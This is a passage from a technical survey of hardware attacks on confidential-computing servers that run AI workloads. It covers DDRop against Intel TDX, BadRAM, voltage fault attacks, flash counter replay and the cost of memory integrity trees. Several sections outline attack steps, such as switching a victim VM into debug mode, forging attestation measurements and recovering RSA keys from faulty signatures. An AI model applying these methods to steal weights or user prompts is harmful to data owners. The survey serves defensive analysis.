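The attacker's virtual machine can then map its memory onto any physical address in the server. The method works every time. It needs no bug in a victim's software, because the hypervisor starts the operation through a normal TDX command and can predict when the writes will take place.

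Reaching an address is not the same as reading what it holds. The processor still uses the attacker's key for the attacker's virtual machine:

- The attacker's own data decrypts correctly, including control data that the TDX module normally keeps out of the virtual machine's reach.
- A different virtual machine's data decrypts to noise. Anything the attacker writes over it will in turn decrypt to noise for the victim.

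The two attacks on TDX use these two situations. One exploits noise in a victim's control data, and the other directly edits the attacker's own control data.

### Switching a victim into debug mode

TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read and change a virtual machine's memory through commands meant for software developers. A flag in the virtual machine's control data turns the mode on. A customer's virtual machine in production has the flag off, so the TDX module rejects the debug commands.

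The attacker maps the victim's control data and overwrites the part that contains the flag. Since the victim's key differs from the attacker's, the new contents decrypt to random-looking bits. The flag is one of those bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning it on.

A failed attempt costs little if the attacker restores the data and tries again with a different value. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

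1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is 75% after two attempts, 97% after five and over 99% after seven.

Once the flag is on, the hypervisor uses the debug commands to copy the victim's memory. The TDX module decrypts the data before returning it, so the attacker receives plaintext without obtaining the victim's key. The attacker then restores the original control data.

Restoring it exactly is possible even without the victim's key. Let C be the original ciphertext at address A, and Kₐ the attacker's key. Reading the line through the attacker's virtual machine produces some meaningless value N, and writing N back at the same address reverses the calculation:

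N = D(Kₐ, A, C)

E(Kₐ, A, N) = C

The victim keeps running, and its later attestation reports show the usual status. A report requested while the flag was briefly on might have shown it, but a customer who checks attestation only at startup, or once an hour, would probably miss it.

On an AI server, the copied memory could include users' prompts and weights waiting to go to the GPU. It could also include the key that NVIDIA's driver shares with the GPU. The hypervisor can already read the encrypted data in the bounce buffers between the processor and the GPU, so with that key it could decrypt the traffic without an interposer on the PCIe link. Link encryption would not prevent this, because the attacker would already have its key from the copied memory.

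The attack works only in logical integrity mode, TDX's default, in which one bit marks whether the last write used any TDX key. The attacker's virtual machine has a TDX key, so the bit stays valid when the attacker's machine overwrites the victim's data.

### Forging a launch measurement

In the other case study, the attacker needs no victim on the server. They start their own virtual machine with any backdoor they want and make it look like one that a customer trusts.

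The TDX module records a launch measurement in the virtual machine's control data, much as AMD's security processor does. The control data is encrypted under the attacker's own key, so the attacker's virtual machine can read it as plaintext through the altered page tables. The virtual machine then replaces its measurement with that of a legitimate workload, whose measurement is often public so that customers can check it. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the TDX module issues a valid one containing the false measurement.

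The attack requires no guessing and works in both TDX modes. In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor computes authentication tags for the attacker's writes as it would for any others, because the attacker is using their own virtual machine's key on that machine's data.

The location checks that some services adopted after TEE.fail would not help against DDRop, because the attestation report comes from a genuine, fully updated processor that may be in the data center where the customer expects it.

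An attacker could also give the backdoored virtual machine a real GPU in the same server. The GPU's certificates and firmware would pass inspection, and the model's owner would have no reason to withhold the decryption key. The attacker would not need to borrow a GPU's attestation from another computer, unlike in the TEE.fail demonstration.

Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop does not give the attacker a reusable signing key. The attacker needs an interposer in place to alter a virtual machine's page tables, so someone must first open each server that will produce false reports and install one. This limits the attack's reach but may not matter to a thief who only needs to receive one model once.

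### What a tag without freshness can detect

The case studies give a practical comparison of the two TDX modes:

| What the attacker does | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Drops writes so that old page-table entries remain | Undetected | Undetected |
| Changes the launch measurement of their own virtual machine | Undetected | Undetected |
| Reads or overwrites a different virtual machine's memory | Undetected | The tag check fails |

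The tag reveals interference between virtual machines because each machine's tags depend on its own key. When the victim reads control data that the attacker has overwritten, the processor checks for a tag made with the victim's key but finds one made with the attacker's, so the debug attack fails.

An integrity tag does not reveal a dropped write. If the interposer drops both the new ciphertext and its new tag, memory still holds the old ciphertext C and its matching tag M. When the processor reads C and recomputes the tag, it gets M, so the check passes. The match confirms only that the processor once wrote this data at this address for this virtual machine, not that the data is current. A longer tag would not help, because the attacker does not need to guess a tag.

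Freshness would require the tag to cover something that changes with each write, such as a version number v, besides the ciphertext, the address-dependent tweak T and the status bits b:

M = MAC(K_M, C, T, b, v)

If the old line is version 7 and the processor has since written version 8, checking the old line against version 8 would fail. The processor would then reject the old page-table entries before following them, and neither case study's attack would get past its first stage. This protection works only if the interposer cannot also roll back the processor's record of the version number.

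Cryptographic integrity still protects a customer whose virtual machine is already running from the debug attack as demonstrated, so an operator who can accept the overhead of the mode has good reason to turn it on. However, the customer first has to rely on attestation to decide whether to trust the virtual machine. Integrity tags don't help the customer if the machine was the attacker's from the beginning, because they then protect the attacker's data.

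The mode also does not protect a running victim from being given old versions of its own data. De Meulemeester and colleagues targeted page tables and control data because errors there give the attacker so much power, but every line of memory has the same weakness.

### Narrower results on SEV-SNP

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's DDR5 servers, but they claim to forge attestation evidence only for Intel TDX. The difference may come partly from how the two systems manage memory.

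SEV-SNP has no encrypted page tables like those in TDX. The hypervisor already controls the tables that lead to physical memory, so it would gain nothing by corrupting them. AMD relies on the reverse map table to stop the hypervisor from misusing them.

A dropped write can still get around the purpose of that table. De Meulemeester and colleagues exploit the commands that a hypervisor uses to move protected memory, a normal operation when it reorganises a server. Suppose the bank's page is at physical address X and contains the balance of 900:

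1. The hypervisor asks AMD's trusted firmware to move the page to Y. The old ciphertext remains at X.
2. The customer withdraws $850, and the program changes the balance at Y to 50.
3. The hypervisor asks the firmware to move the page back to X, and the interposer drops the writes.
4. The program reads X and finds 900.

In this sequence, the firmware carries out both moves and updates the owner's record correctly. The old ciphertext is valid because the same virtual machine wrote it at the same address. The attacker has restored an earlier state without learning what the page contains.

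Such a rollback might restore a password that an administrator has changed, or a user account that they have deleted. But the attacker has to find a page whose old contents are useful, and the encryption hides those contents. This makes a rollback harder to exploit than TDX's debug mode, which gives the attacker a readable copy of everything.

A software-only attack on SEV-SNP suggests why AMD's table itself would be an attractive target. *Mior* (2026) describes how the attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's startup checks pass, although the real memory protections were never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change confidential virtual machines' memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

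Mior effectively prevents the initial writes to the table from reaching their destination. An interposer that dropped those writes might achieve the same result, but it would also have to pass the startup checks. Mior passes them by answering from its own device, whereas DDRop can only leave the module's old contents in place.

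## Which attacks go through unprotected management buses?

Encrypting PCIe, NVLink and main memory does not protect the slower connections that carry settings, power commands and firmware. Attackers have used these connections to forge attestation on AMD servers and to extract keys from Intel SGX enclaves. AMD added a check at boot to counter one of these attacks. Attacks on the supply voltage are harder to stop, because the wrong voltage makes the processor itself miscalculate.

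### What the slow connections carry

| Connection | What it carries | What an attacker on its wires could gain |
|---|---|---|
| SMBus, I2C and I3C | Memory modules' data sheets, temperatures, inventory, some device settings | False settings and false health data |
| Power control (SVID on Intel, SVI2 on AMD, PMBus on many servers) | The voltage that the processor should receive | Errors in the processor's calculations, or a destroyed processor |
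| SPI flash connection | Firmware and saved security data | A return to older data |
| JTAG | Debugging commands and a chip's internal state | Direct access to data inside the chip, if the port is active |

The encryption hardware on a PCIe port or memory controller handles only the traffic that passes through it. Management buses have their own wires and protocols, and many of those protocols use no cryptographic keys. These buses also carry settings, such as voltage, that affect chips working on decrypted data. If a low voltage causes a calculation error, the memory controller encrypts the wrong result as it would a correct one.

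### BadRAM and the memory module's data sheet

A memory module's configuration chip, or SPD (serial presence detect) chip, holds the module's data sheet. According to heise online, computers have relied on these chips for around 30 years, often with poor security.

BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, makes the chip overstate the module's size. Suppose a module has 16 cells but reports 32. The processor then uses 5-bit addresses, and the module ignores the first bit:

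| Owner | Address | In binary | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's virtual machine | 4 | 00100 | 4 |
| The hypervisor | 20 | 10100 | 4 |

The hypervisor can then use address 20 to replay the bank's old ciphertext, as with Battering RAM.

The attacker needs only one-time access to the module and about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The false size stays in the configuration chip, so no device has to remain on the wires. AMD also lists two routes that need no physical access: privileged software, if the module leaves the chip unlocked, and control over BIOS updates.

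BadRAM forges SEV-SNP attestation reports. SGX and TDX already checked for memory aliases at boot, which stopped the attack. AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors needed new firmware to add this check.

With that firmware, one bit in the attestation report shows whether the check has finished since the last reset and found no aliases. A customer can refuse to send data to an AMD server until the bit is set.

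AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their configuration chips. A lock stops software from rewriting the chip, but an interposer between the chip and the processor could still return a false memory size, and an attacker could replace the chip. The boot check is the better defense because it tests the memory itself, but Battering RAM evades it by creating aliases only after the check has finished.

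Not all manufacturers follow the advice on locking. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* reports that Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one line of consumer modules with no write protection on the chip.

### How a low voltage reveals a key

A processor gets its supply voltage from a regulator on the motherboard. It sends requests to the regulator, which supplies more power for heavy work and less when the processor is idle. If the voltage drops too far, signals inside the processor arrive late and some calculations give wrong answers. A larger drop crashes the machine, so an attacker looks for the narrow range of voltages that causes errors without a crash.

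One wrong answer can be enough to reveal an RSA signing key. The security of RSA rests on a public number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, many programs compute a signature in two halves, one using p and the other using q, and then combine them. If an error affects only the q half, the correct signature s and the faulty signature s′ still leave the same remainder when divided by p. Their difference is therefore a multiple of p:

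p = gcd(s − s′, n)

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds quickly even for very large numbers. As a toy example, suppose n = 187, s = 100 and s′ = 78. The difference between the signatures is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 187 is 11. Dividing 187 by 11 gives 17, so the attacker now has both secret primes. A refinement of this method needs only the faulty signature and the signed message.

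### VoltPillager and PMFault

In *VoltPillager* (2020), Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues attached a device costing about $30 to SVID, the bus that carries an Intel processor's voltage requests to the voltage regulator. SVID has no cryptographic authentication, so the regulator carried out the device's commands as if they came from the processor.

The researchers tested desktop and small-computer processors from Intel's seventh and ninth generations, with client SGX and current updates. They recovered an RSA key from an enclave and the encryption key from an unmodified Microsoft sample program that encrypts files inside an enclave. They produced a fault in the sample program in less than 15 seconds, then computed the key in about two minutes.

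They also found that a low voltage could briefly delay writes to the processor's cache, so a program that changed a value and immediately read it back could get the old value. The integrity tree in client SGX could not detect this, because the error occurred before the data left the processor.

Intel had already disabled voltage control from software after an earlier attack, Plundervolt, and made SGX attestation report whether that control was off. A device on the bus bypasses the software control, so attestation still reports it as off. Intel told the researchers that opening the case and tampering with the hardware were outside SGX's threat model, and it planned no further fix.

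Chen and colleagues point out that adding authentication to SVID would not solve the problem. The regulator turns each command into electrical pulses that control the power supply. An attacker could disconnect the regulator's output and send their own pulses, or replace the regulator. A reliable defense therefore has to detect the wrong voltage from inside the processor.

Servers often have a second power-control bus, PMBus, which can override the voltage that the processor requests. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, reached it on a Supermicro server board through the baseboard management controller. This attack ran entirely in software and needed administrator rights on the host. However, it also demonstrated what an attacker with direct access to the PMBus wires could do:

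- In 253 attempts to extract an RSA key from an SGX enclave, 194 caused errors and 66 revealed the key. The tests took 545 minutes, or about one key every eight minutes.
- By raising the voltage to nearly twice the processor's rated maximum, the researchers permanently destroyed two Xeon processors.

The next generation of Supermicro boards already had defenses when the researchers reported the problem. The newer board they examined checks signatures on the management controller's firmware, filters the commands that the controller sends to PMBus, and does not connect the processor to the regulator's PMBus port. These changes block the software attack, but a device attached directly to the regulator's wires would bypass them. Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a hard-wired voltage limit, which would protect the processor from destruction but not from a voltage that is too low.

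An attacker might also reach the bus through a plug-in card. On the board in the study, a PCIe card can connect to the same management wires, though Supermicro ships the board with that connection off. If someone has turned it on, the attacker might only need to insert a modified card.

### The voltage attack on AMD's security processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a voltage attack on the processor that manages AMD's memory keys and signs its attestation reports. The attack needs physical access and equipment costing less than $50. It worked on EPYC servers from Zen 1 through Zen 3, the generation that introduced SEV-SNP.

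The security processor starts from permanent code that AMD cannot update. This code loads a public key from flash memory, confirms that the key is AMD's, and uses it to check the rest of the firmware. A brief voltage drop during startup makes the code accept the attacker's key instead. The security processor then runs firmware that the attacker has signed.

With that firmware, an attacker can decrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory. They can also extract the secrets behind the attestation keys and use them to forge attestation reports elsewhere without returning to the server.

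AMD designed SEV-SNP to recover from stolen attestation keys. Each key depends on the installed firmware version, so an update produces a new key and customers can refuse the old one. But the attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives all these keys, so the attacker can compute a valid key for any version. Updating the firmware does not help, and the customer would have to stop trusting that chip.

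AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. The study predates Zen 4 and Zen 5, so it does not establish whether their security processors are vulnerable to the same attack.

### What later hardware changed

Intel added a sensor against such attacks to its 12th-generation Core processors. The sensor detects signals that arrive too late, whether the cause is a change in voltage, a change in clock speed or an electromagnetic pulse. Black Hat's *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022) calls it Intel's first active detection of this kind in high-volume products.

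The sensor protects Intel's management engine, a separate small processor in the chipset, and Intel introduced it for consumer computers. Its use there is not evidence that the cores of a Xeon server running TDX have similar protection. Nemiroff (2022), in *Fault Injection Detection Circuits*, notes that the sensor also misses an attack that raises the voltage and the clock speed together, since the higher voltage lets signals keep up with the faster clock.

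Without such a sensor, software can repeat important calculations and compare the results. Chen and colleagues rarely saw the same error twice in neighboring instructions, so this would probably expose most faults. Protecting a whole program this way would slow it considerably, so for an AI service it makes more sense to protect the few routines that handle keys than the billions of multiplications in a model.

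### Replay in the firmware's flash memory

A computer stores its firmware in a flash chip, which it reads over a bus called SPI. On many computers, the same chip holds saved data for a firmware TPM, a security function inside the processor that protects keys and limits how often someone can guess a PIN. The processor encrypts this data and adds an authentication tag. As with main memory, that doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of the data together with its old tag.

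Some flash chips therefore include a *replay-protected monotonic counter*, which should only ever increase. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key, which they set up once during manufacture. At startup, the processor sends a random number r and the chip returns its counter value c with a tag:

M = MAC(K, r, c)

K is a session key that both sides derive from the shared secret. The random number prevents an interposer from replaying an earlier answer. If the saved data doesn't match the counter, the processor rejects it.

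Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, used an interposer on the SPI bus to defeat this scheme on two laptops. The first, an HP laptop with an AMD processor, never checked that the counter had actually increased. In outline, suppose the saved data and the counter are both at version 7:

1. Someone enters a wrong PIN. The processor saves version 8, which records the failed attempt, and tells the flash chip to increase its counter.
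2. The interposer blocks the command and reports success. The chip's normal success message carries no tag, so the interposer can fake it without a key.
3. The attacker restarts the laptop and restores version 7 of the data.
4. The processor requests the counter and receives a genuine, correctly tagged 7. It accepts the old data, and the failed attempt disappears from the record.

DDRop works on the same principle. AMD could fix the flash problem with a firmware update that makes the processor read the counter after each increase, but main memory has no such counter.

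The second laptop, made by Framework, has an Intel processor that does check the counter. Its flash chip came from Winbond, the leading maker of this type of memory. A well-timed voltage drop made the chip leak its session key, and the interposer could then tag any counter value. Intel used the same input for the session key at every startup, so the attacker had to extract the key only once.

The team used these replays to guess PINs without triggering the usual lockouts:

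| Target | Worst case with lockouts | Worst case with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 4-digit Windows Hello PIN | 69 days | 40 hours |
| 6-digit PIN for BitLocker disk encryption | 19 years | 20 days |

These times come from measured guessing speeds. In the Windows Hello demonstration, the team found the PIN after 236 guesses and 57 minutes, not counting a pause to fix its guessing script.

Two AMD desktops without the special counters were even easier to attack. The researchers overwrote the flash chip with an old copy of its contents, and the processor accepted it. All three Intel computers without such counters detected the old copy, probably because of a separate counter in Intel's management engine.

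None of the chip makers had committed to a fix when the study appeared. Winbond was considering a new chip design, and AMD was still reviewing the report. Microsoft planned to raise its recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs from four digits to six.

### What the flash attack means for servers

Werling and colleagues didn't test servers, and their main result matters less for them. Customers don't protect confidential virtual machines with four-digit PINs, so an attacker would gain little by resetting a limit on guesses. A virtual machine also gets a new memory key at each launch, so there is no old key in flash memory to restore.

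An attacker might instead restore old firmware with a known flaw to the SPI flash chip from which EPYC processors load their security processor's firmware. But SEV-SNP includes the firmware version in its attestation report and ties the signing key to that version, so a customer who requires a minimum version can reject the server. This protection does not need a counter in the flash chip. It fails only if the attacker has already extracted the secret behind the signing keys, as in the 2021 voltage attack.

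The risk is greater for an operator who uses a server's firmware TPM to protect disks with a short PIN. If the server handles its saved data as the AMD computers in the study did, someone who steals the server could guess the PIN in the same way. A long random password would make the replay nearly useless.

The attack also takes more work than installing a memory interposer, because the team had to remove the flash chip from the board. It would be easier on a server whose flash chip is in a socket or on a removable module.

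### JTAG and monitoring on NVIDIA GPUs

JTAG is an interface that engineers use to test and debug chips. Depending on the chip, it can stop the processor and read or change its internal registers. An active JTAG port on a GPU could therefore expose weights and prompts after the GPU has decrypted them, and link encryption would not prevent this.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable JTAG in confidential mode. The GPUs also block every path from the baseboard management controller that could reach a customer's data. On the remaining paths, including SMBus, the controller can read only basic information about the card's health.

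This approach works well against an interposer because it doesn't depend on who sends the request. A device on the SMBus wires gets no more from the GPU than the real management controller would. The device could still read the health data, and if that includes temperature or power use, the readings might reveal when the GPU is busy. The device might also falsify the readings and make the server slow down or switch off a healthy GPU.

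NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters too, because detailed measurements of a program's activity could reveal what it is doing. Developers can turn them back on in a mode that keeps the encryption running. A customer with sensitive data should avoid that mode, because the counters can be on even when the links are encrypted.

These restrictions cover access to the GPU but not every wire on its board. NVIDIA's threat model includes "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The white paper does not mention attacks on the GPU's supply voltage, so a customer cannot assume that confidential mode would detect such an attack.

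### Secured messages on management buses

Devices on a management bus can protect their messages with SPDM, which also sets up keys for PCIe link encryption. The messages usually travel in MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), a format that works over SMBus, I3C and PCIe. Within an SPDM session, a temperature report or a firmware command has much the same protection as a packet on an encrypted PCIe link.

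It is unclear how many servers use these secured messages. Support for SPDM doesn't show that a device uses them, because the device may use the protocol only to prove its identity and then send ordinary messages unencrypted. NVIDIA's white paper describes an SPDM session between the driver and the GPU, but for SMBus it mentions only limits on access, not encryption. An operator would have to ask which devices open secured sessions on their management buses, and whether those devices still accept unprotected commands.

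Even full adoption of secured messages would leave most of the attacks in this section possible. A memory module's configuration chip only stores data and has no key for opening a session. SPI flash chips use their own counter protocol. JTAG gives direct access to a chip's circuits, so disabling it is safest. Secured messages could authenticate commands to a voltage regulator, but an attacker could still replace the regulator or take over its output.

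## What would it cost to give large memories integrity and freshness?

Intel has already sold memory encryption that detects replay. The engine in its older desktop and laptop processors keeps a counter for every line of memory and relies on nothing outside the processor. For a terabyte of data, the same design would need about 274 GB of counters and tags, and a single read could take 11 memory accesses. Researchers have since cut the average slowdown from adding freshness to 3% or less in simulation, but their designs require the customer to trust a second chip, and no manufacturer appears to sell one.

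### The memory encryption engine in client SGX

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the engine that Intel built into its sixth-generation Core processors. By default, the processor reserves 128 MB of main memory at boot. Enclaves can use 96 MB of this, and the engine needs the rest to check their data.

Every 64-byte line has a 56-bit counter, called its *version*, which changes with each write. The engine encrypts the line in counter mode using its address A and version v, so the same balance gives a new ciphertext every time. It then computes a 56-bit tag from the ciphertext C:

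M = MAC(K_M, C, A, v)

The versions don't fit on the chip, so the engine keeps them in main memory and has to protect them too. It packs eight of them into one line with a tag, and computes that tag using a counter one level up. It packs those counters the same way, using counters at the next level to compute their tags. Main memory holds four such levels. The counters above them form the root of the tree and stay in 4 KB of storage on the processor.

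A read works like this:

1. The engine fetches the data, its tag and the four lines of counters that lead up to the root.
2. It checks the top line of counters using the counter on the chip, then each lower line using the counter above it.
3. It uses the version, which it can now trust, to check the data's tag.
4. If every check passes, it decrypts the data and releases it to the processor's cache.

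On a write, the engine first checks the old contents in the same way. It then increases the version and one counter at each level, including the root, and computes new tags for everything that changed. Without the initial check, an attacker could roll back a neighboring version in the same line, and the engine would compute a valid tag for the altered line.

If any tag is wrong, the engine discards the data and blocks all further memory access. The computer hangs and has to restart with new keys, so an attacker gets one guess per restart. Gueron calculates that a successful guess would take about two million years, even with a restart every millisecond.

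### How the tree detects stale data

Suppose the bank's program runs in an enclave on such a processor. Version 7 of a line contained the balance of 900, and version 8 contains 50. An interposer tries to restore the 900:

| What the interposer rolls back | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| The data and its tag | The engine checks them with version 8, but the tag belongs to version 7 |
| The versions as well | The counter one level up has increased, so the tag on the line of versions is wrong |
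| Every counter in main memory | The counter on the chip has increased, so the tag on the top line is wrong |

Dropping the write of 50 fails for the same reason. If the interposer drops only the data, the old line no longer matches its updated version. If it also drops the new tags and counters, main memory is consistent but old, and it no longer matches the updated root on the chip. A device like De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop could therefore crash this machine but could not make it accept an old balance.

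### A tree for one terabyte

One terabyte is 2^40 bytes, or 2^34 lines of 64 bytes. The 4 KB root has room for 512 counters, which is 2^9, and each level of an eight-way tree multiplies the number of protected lines by 2^3. With d levels in main memory, the tree is large enough when

9 + 3d ≥ 34

This requires at least 9 levels, compared with 4 for client SGX. A read that has to fetch every level takes 11 memory accesses (the data, its tag and 9 lines of counters) instead of 6.

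| Contents of main memory | Client SGX | The same design for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | 96 MB | 1,024 GB |
| Tags for the data | 12 MB | 128 GB |
| Versions | 12 MB | 128 GB |
| Higher levels of the tree | 1.7 MB | 18 GB |
| Tags and counters as a share of the data | 27% | 27% |

Client SGX reserved slightly more, 32 MB out of 128, because it left gaps that make addresses easier to calculate.

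Tags and counters take up the same share of memory whatever its size. On a DGX B300 with 4 TB, they would use about 0.85 TB and leave 3.15 TB for data. Nearly half of this overhead comes from the tags for the data, which a server could keep in its error-correction (ECC) storage, as TDX does in cryptographic integrity mode. This would reduce the overhead to about 14% of the data, but the tree would have just as many levels, and fetching them would take just as much bandwidth.

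### What caching saves

The engine keeps recently used counters in a small cache on the processor. An interposer cannot alter those copies, so the engine can stop climbing the tree at the first cached counter it finds. If the version is in the cache, a read takes two memory accesses, one for the data and one for its tag. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for servers, notes that with more of the tree on the chip, the processor does not have to update the root on every write.

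How often this works depends on the program. One line of versions covers 512 bytes of data, and a line at the next level covers 4 KB. A program that reads a model's weights in order will usually find the counters it needs already in the cache, while one that follows links through a large graph jumps to a different branch of the tree almost every time.

Gueron measured the engine on an early version of the processor, using a program that plays the board game Go. Across ten inputs, the program ran 2.2 to 14% slower, averaging 5.5%, but it fitted entirely into the protected 96 MB. A larger program has to keep moving pages in and out of that region. *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) cites research in which some programs ran five times slower as a result.

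The evidence for larger trees comes from simulation. *SecDDR* simulates a four-core computer with 16 GB of memory, in which an eight-way tree caused a 38.8% slowdown. A server with terabytes of memory would need a deeper tree. For 28 TB, Dong and colleagues give a worst case of 10 to 13 extra accesses and report that even large caches hold the right counter only 60 to 70% of the time.

### Smaller counters

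Neighboring lines often have similar versions, because programs tend to write whole blocks of memory together. If four lines have versions 1000, 1001, 1000 and 1002, the engine can store 1000 once and then the differences 0, 1, 0 and 2. A design called VAULT fits up to 64 counters into one line this way, and another, Morphable Counters, fits 128.

With 128 counters in each line, including those in the root, a tree for 1 TB needs three levels instead of nine, and the versions take up 8 GB instead of 128 GB. But the small differences overflow sooner, and the engine then has to choose a new shared number and re-encrypt every line that depends on it.

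In the *SecDDR* simulation, the 128-way tree was only about 3% faster than a 64-way one and about 9% slower than encryption alone. These results favor the trees because the simulation assumed that counters never overflow.

Compact trees also need a version for every line, which the AES-XTS encryption in current servers does not have, so Intel or AMD would have to change the encryption as well as add the tree. Repeated values would then no longer produce repeated ciphertexts, which would also stop the method that TEE.fail used to recover keys.

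### Protecting only the most important memory

An integrity tree adds little overhead when it protects a small amount of memory. According to *SecDDR*, Apple's Secure Enclave Processor, like client SGX, limits replay protection to a small part of memory.

Software can extend protection from a small region of memory to a larger one. The survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) describes databases that keep most of their data outside the enclave and check it with their own integrity tree. This works on client SGX because the tree's root is stored in enclave memory, which is safe from replay. On a current server, an interposer could roll back the root along with the data, so software can't guarantee freshness there unless at least a little memory is already protected from replay.

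A server could also use a hardware tree to protect only its page tables. Each 4 KB page needs an 8-byte entry, so the entries for 1 TB of memory fill about 2 GB. By the same arithmetic, an eight-way tree over them needs six levels and about 0.5 GB of tags and counters. It would detect the old page-table entries that both DDRop attacks on TDX begin with. An attacker could still replay ordinary data, such as the bank's balance, because the tree would not cover it. This estimate covers the tree's size but not how much it would slow the server.

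### Keeping versions in trusted memory

The tree is needed only because an attacker can access the versions. Dong and colleagues propose storing them in a separate device, Toleo, whose memory chips and control logic share one sealed package. The processor authenticates the device at boot and reads versions from it over an encrypted CXL link, which has its own protection against replay. The data and tags stay in ordinary memory.

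One 168 GB device would serve a rack of four servers with 28 TB of memory in total. To make the versions fit, Toleo normally uses 12 bytes for each 4 KB page, which hold one shared version and 64 marks, one for each line. A write to a line sets its mark, and once all 64 are set, the device increases the shared version and clears the marks. Versions for pages with less regular writes take up more space. The average across the tests was about 17 bytes per page, or 4.3 GB for each terabyte of data.

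Toleo also saves space by storing only the last 27 bits of each 64-bit version. Such a short number will eventually repeat, so the device starts it at a random value and keeps it secret. An attacker who replays an old line has a 1 in 134 million chance that its version matches the current one, and a failed attempt shuts the processor down.

In simulations of 12 programs, encryption and tags slowed the computer by 18% on average, and Toleo added another 1 to 2%. One program, a small language model, wrote to memory so regularly that more than 96% of its pages used the 12-byte format. The database Memcached, which accesses scattered memory locations, slowed by a further 11%. Most of the total slowdown came from fetching tags, so keeping them in ECC storage could probably reduce it.

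CXL can't carry memory traffic through switches in an encrypted stream that the switches can't read, although Dong and colleagues assume it can for the link to the device. The customer would therefore have to trust every switch on the route, or the operator would have to connect the device directly to each server.

### Authenticating the memory module

*SecDDR* protects the wires instead of the stored data. It adds a small encryption circuit to the ECC chips on each memory module. At startup, the processor checks the chips' certificates and sets up a shared key and starting count with them. Both ends then increase the count with every transfer, as on an encrypted PCIe link.

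When the bank's program writes its balance, the processor computes a tag from the encrypted data and its address, encrypts the tag with the current count, and sends it to the ECC chip. The chip decrypts the tag and stores it without checking it. On a read, the chip encrypts the stored tag with the new count and returns it with the data, and the processor checks the tag. The module therefore needs very little new logic.

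| What the interposer does | How the design responds |
|---|---|
| Replays old data with its old encrypted tag | The count has changed, so the tag decrypts incorrectly |
| Drops a write | The chip's count falls behind, and later reads fail |
| Turns a write into a read | Reads use even counts and writes use odd ones, so the two ends no longer match |
| Sends a write to a different address | An encrypted checksum covers the address, so the chip can refuse the write |
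| Swaps in a module with old contents | The module's count does not match the processor's |

An attacker who taps the wires between the chips on the module gains nothing either, because old data replayed from the other chips won't match the current tag in the ECC chip.

The weakest part is the address checksum, which has only 16 bits. *SecDDR* estimates that an attacker would need more than a thousand years to guess one while hiding the failures among natural transmission errors, but this assumes that someone monitors the error rate. Another problem is that DDRop blocks the alert a module sends after rejecting a write. To protect against such a device, the ECC chip would have to leave its count unchanged whenever it rejects a write, so that the next read fails even if the alert never arrives.

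In simulation, SecDDR ran within 1% of the speed of memory that had only AES-XTS encryption, and within 3% when both used counter mode. Its circuits add less than 5% to a module's power consumption. An operator who also wanted to hide repeated values from a passive tap would need counter mode, which has higher overhead.

An earlier design, InvisiMem, puts a trusted controller in the same package as the memory and has both ends authenticate every message. It also encrypts addresses and sends dummy traffic, so an observer cannot tell where or when the processor accesses memory. In Dong and colleagues' simulation, InvisiMem slowed programs by 29% on average.

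All the designs in this table detect replayed data and dropped writes:

| Design | What the customer must trust besides the processor | Average slowdown | Hides repeated values | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Nothing | 5.5% | Yes | Measured on hardware |
| 128-way tree | Nothing | About 9% compared with encryption alone | Yes | Simulated |
| Toleo | One sealed memory device | 1–2% on top of encryption and tags | Yes | Simulated |
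| SecDDR | The ECC chips | Up to 1% with AES-XTS, 3% with counter mode | Only in counter mode | Simulated |
| InvisiMem | All memory packages | 29% compared with no protection | Yes, and addresses | Simulated |

The percentages come from different baselines and different programs, so they do not give a reliable ranking. A clearer difference is that SecDDR depends on a private key staying secret in an ECC chip outside the processor, while a tree does not. Someone who extracts that key could build a false module that passes every check.

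*YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the memory compute on the data. The processor and the memory share a key, so either can decrypt data, work on it and encrypt it again. Only ciphertext with an authentication tag crosses the bus. For small language models, the paper reports overheads of 34% with 8-bit numbers and 9.3% with 32-bit numbers, compared with the same computation in memory without encryption. The design targets small devices outside data centers, and these figures do not predict the overhead of freshness in a server.

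### Moving memory into the processor package

If memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, an interposer has no exposed wires to attach to. The processor then needs no integrity tree or extra link encryption against this attacker, who can't observe the addresses either. GPUs already rely on this for their high-bandwidth memory.

According to Dong and colleagues, the connections inside such a package are 30 micrometers or less, 50 to 300 times smaller than those of an ordinary memory bus, and are buried between layers of silicon. They argue that exposing these connections always destroys the chip. That is a reasonable assumption if the attacker is a technician with a few minutes at a server, but neither their paper nor *SecDDR* tests it, and both exclude attacks inside a package.

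Capacity is the main obstacle to replacing memory modules with stacked memory. A stack of 16 memory chips with 32 gigabits each holds 64 GB, so a package with four stacks holds 256 GB. Matching the 4 TB in a large DGX B300 would take 16 packages. Dong and colleagues consider stacked memory far too expensive to replace all the memory in a rack. Operators also can't swap out a faulty stack as they can a module.

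A processor could instead keep only the versions in its package. At Toleo's average compression, a terabyte of ordinary memory needs 4.3 GB of versions, which would easily fit in a single stack. The customer would then have to trust only the processor package, as with client SGX, and the versions would not need to cross a CXL link. Neither paper simulates this combination, but it seems feasible given these sizes.

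### The state of products and standards

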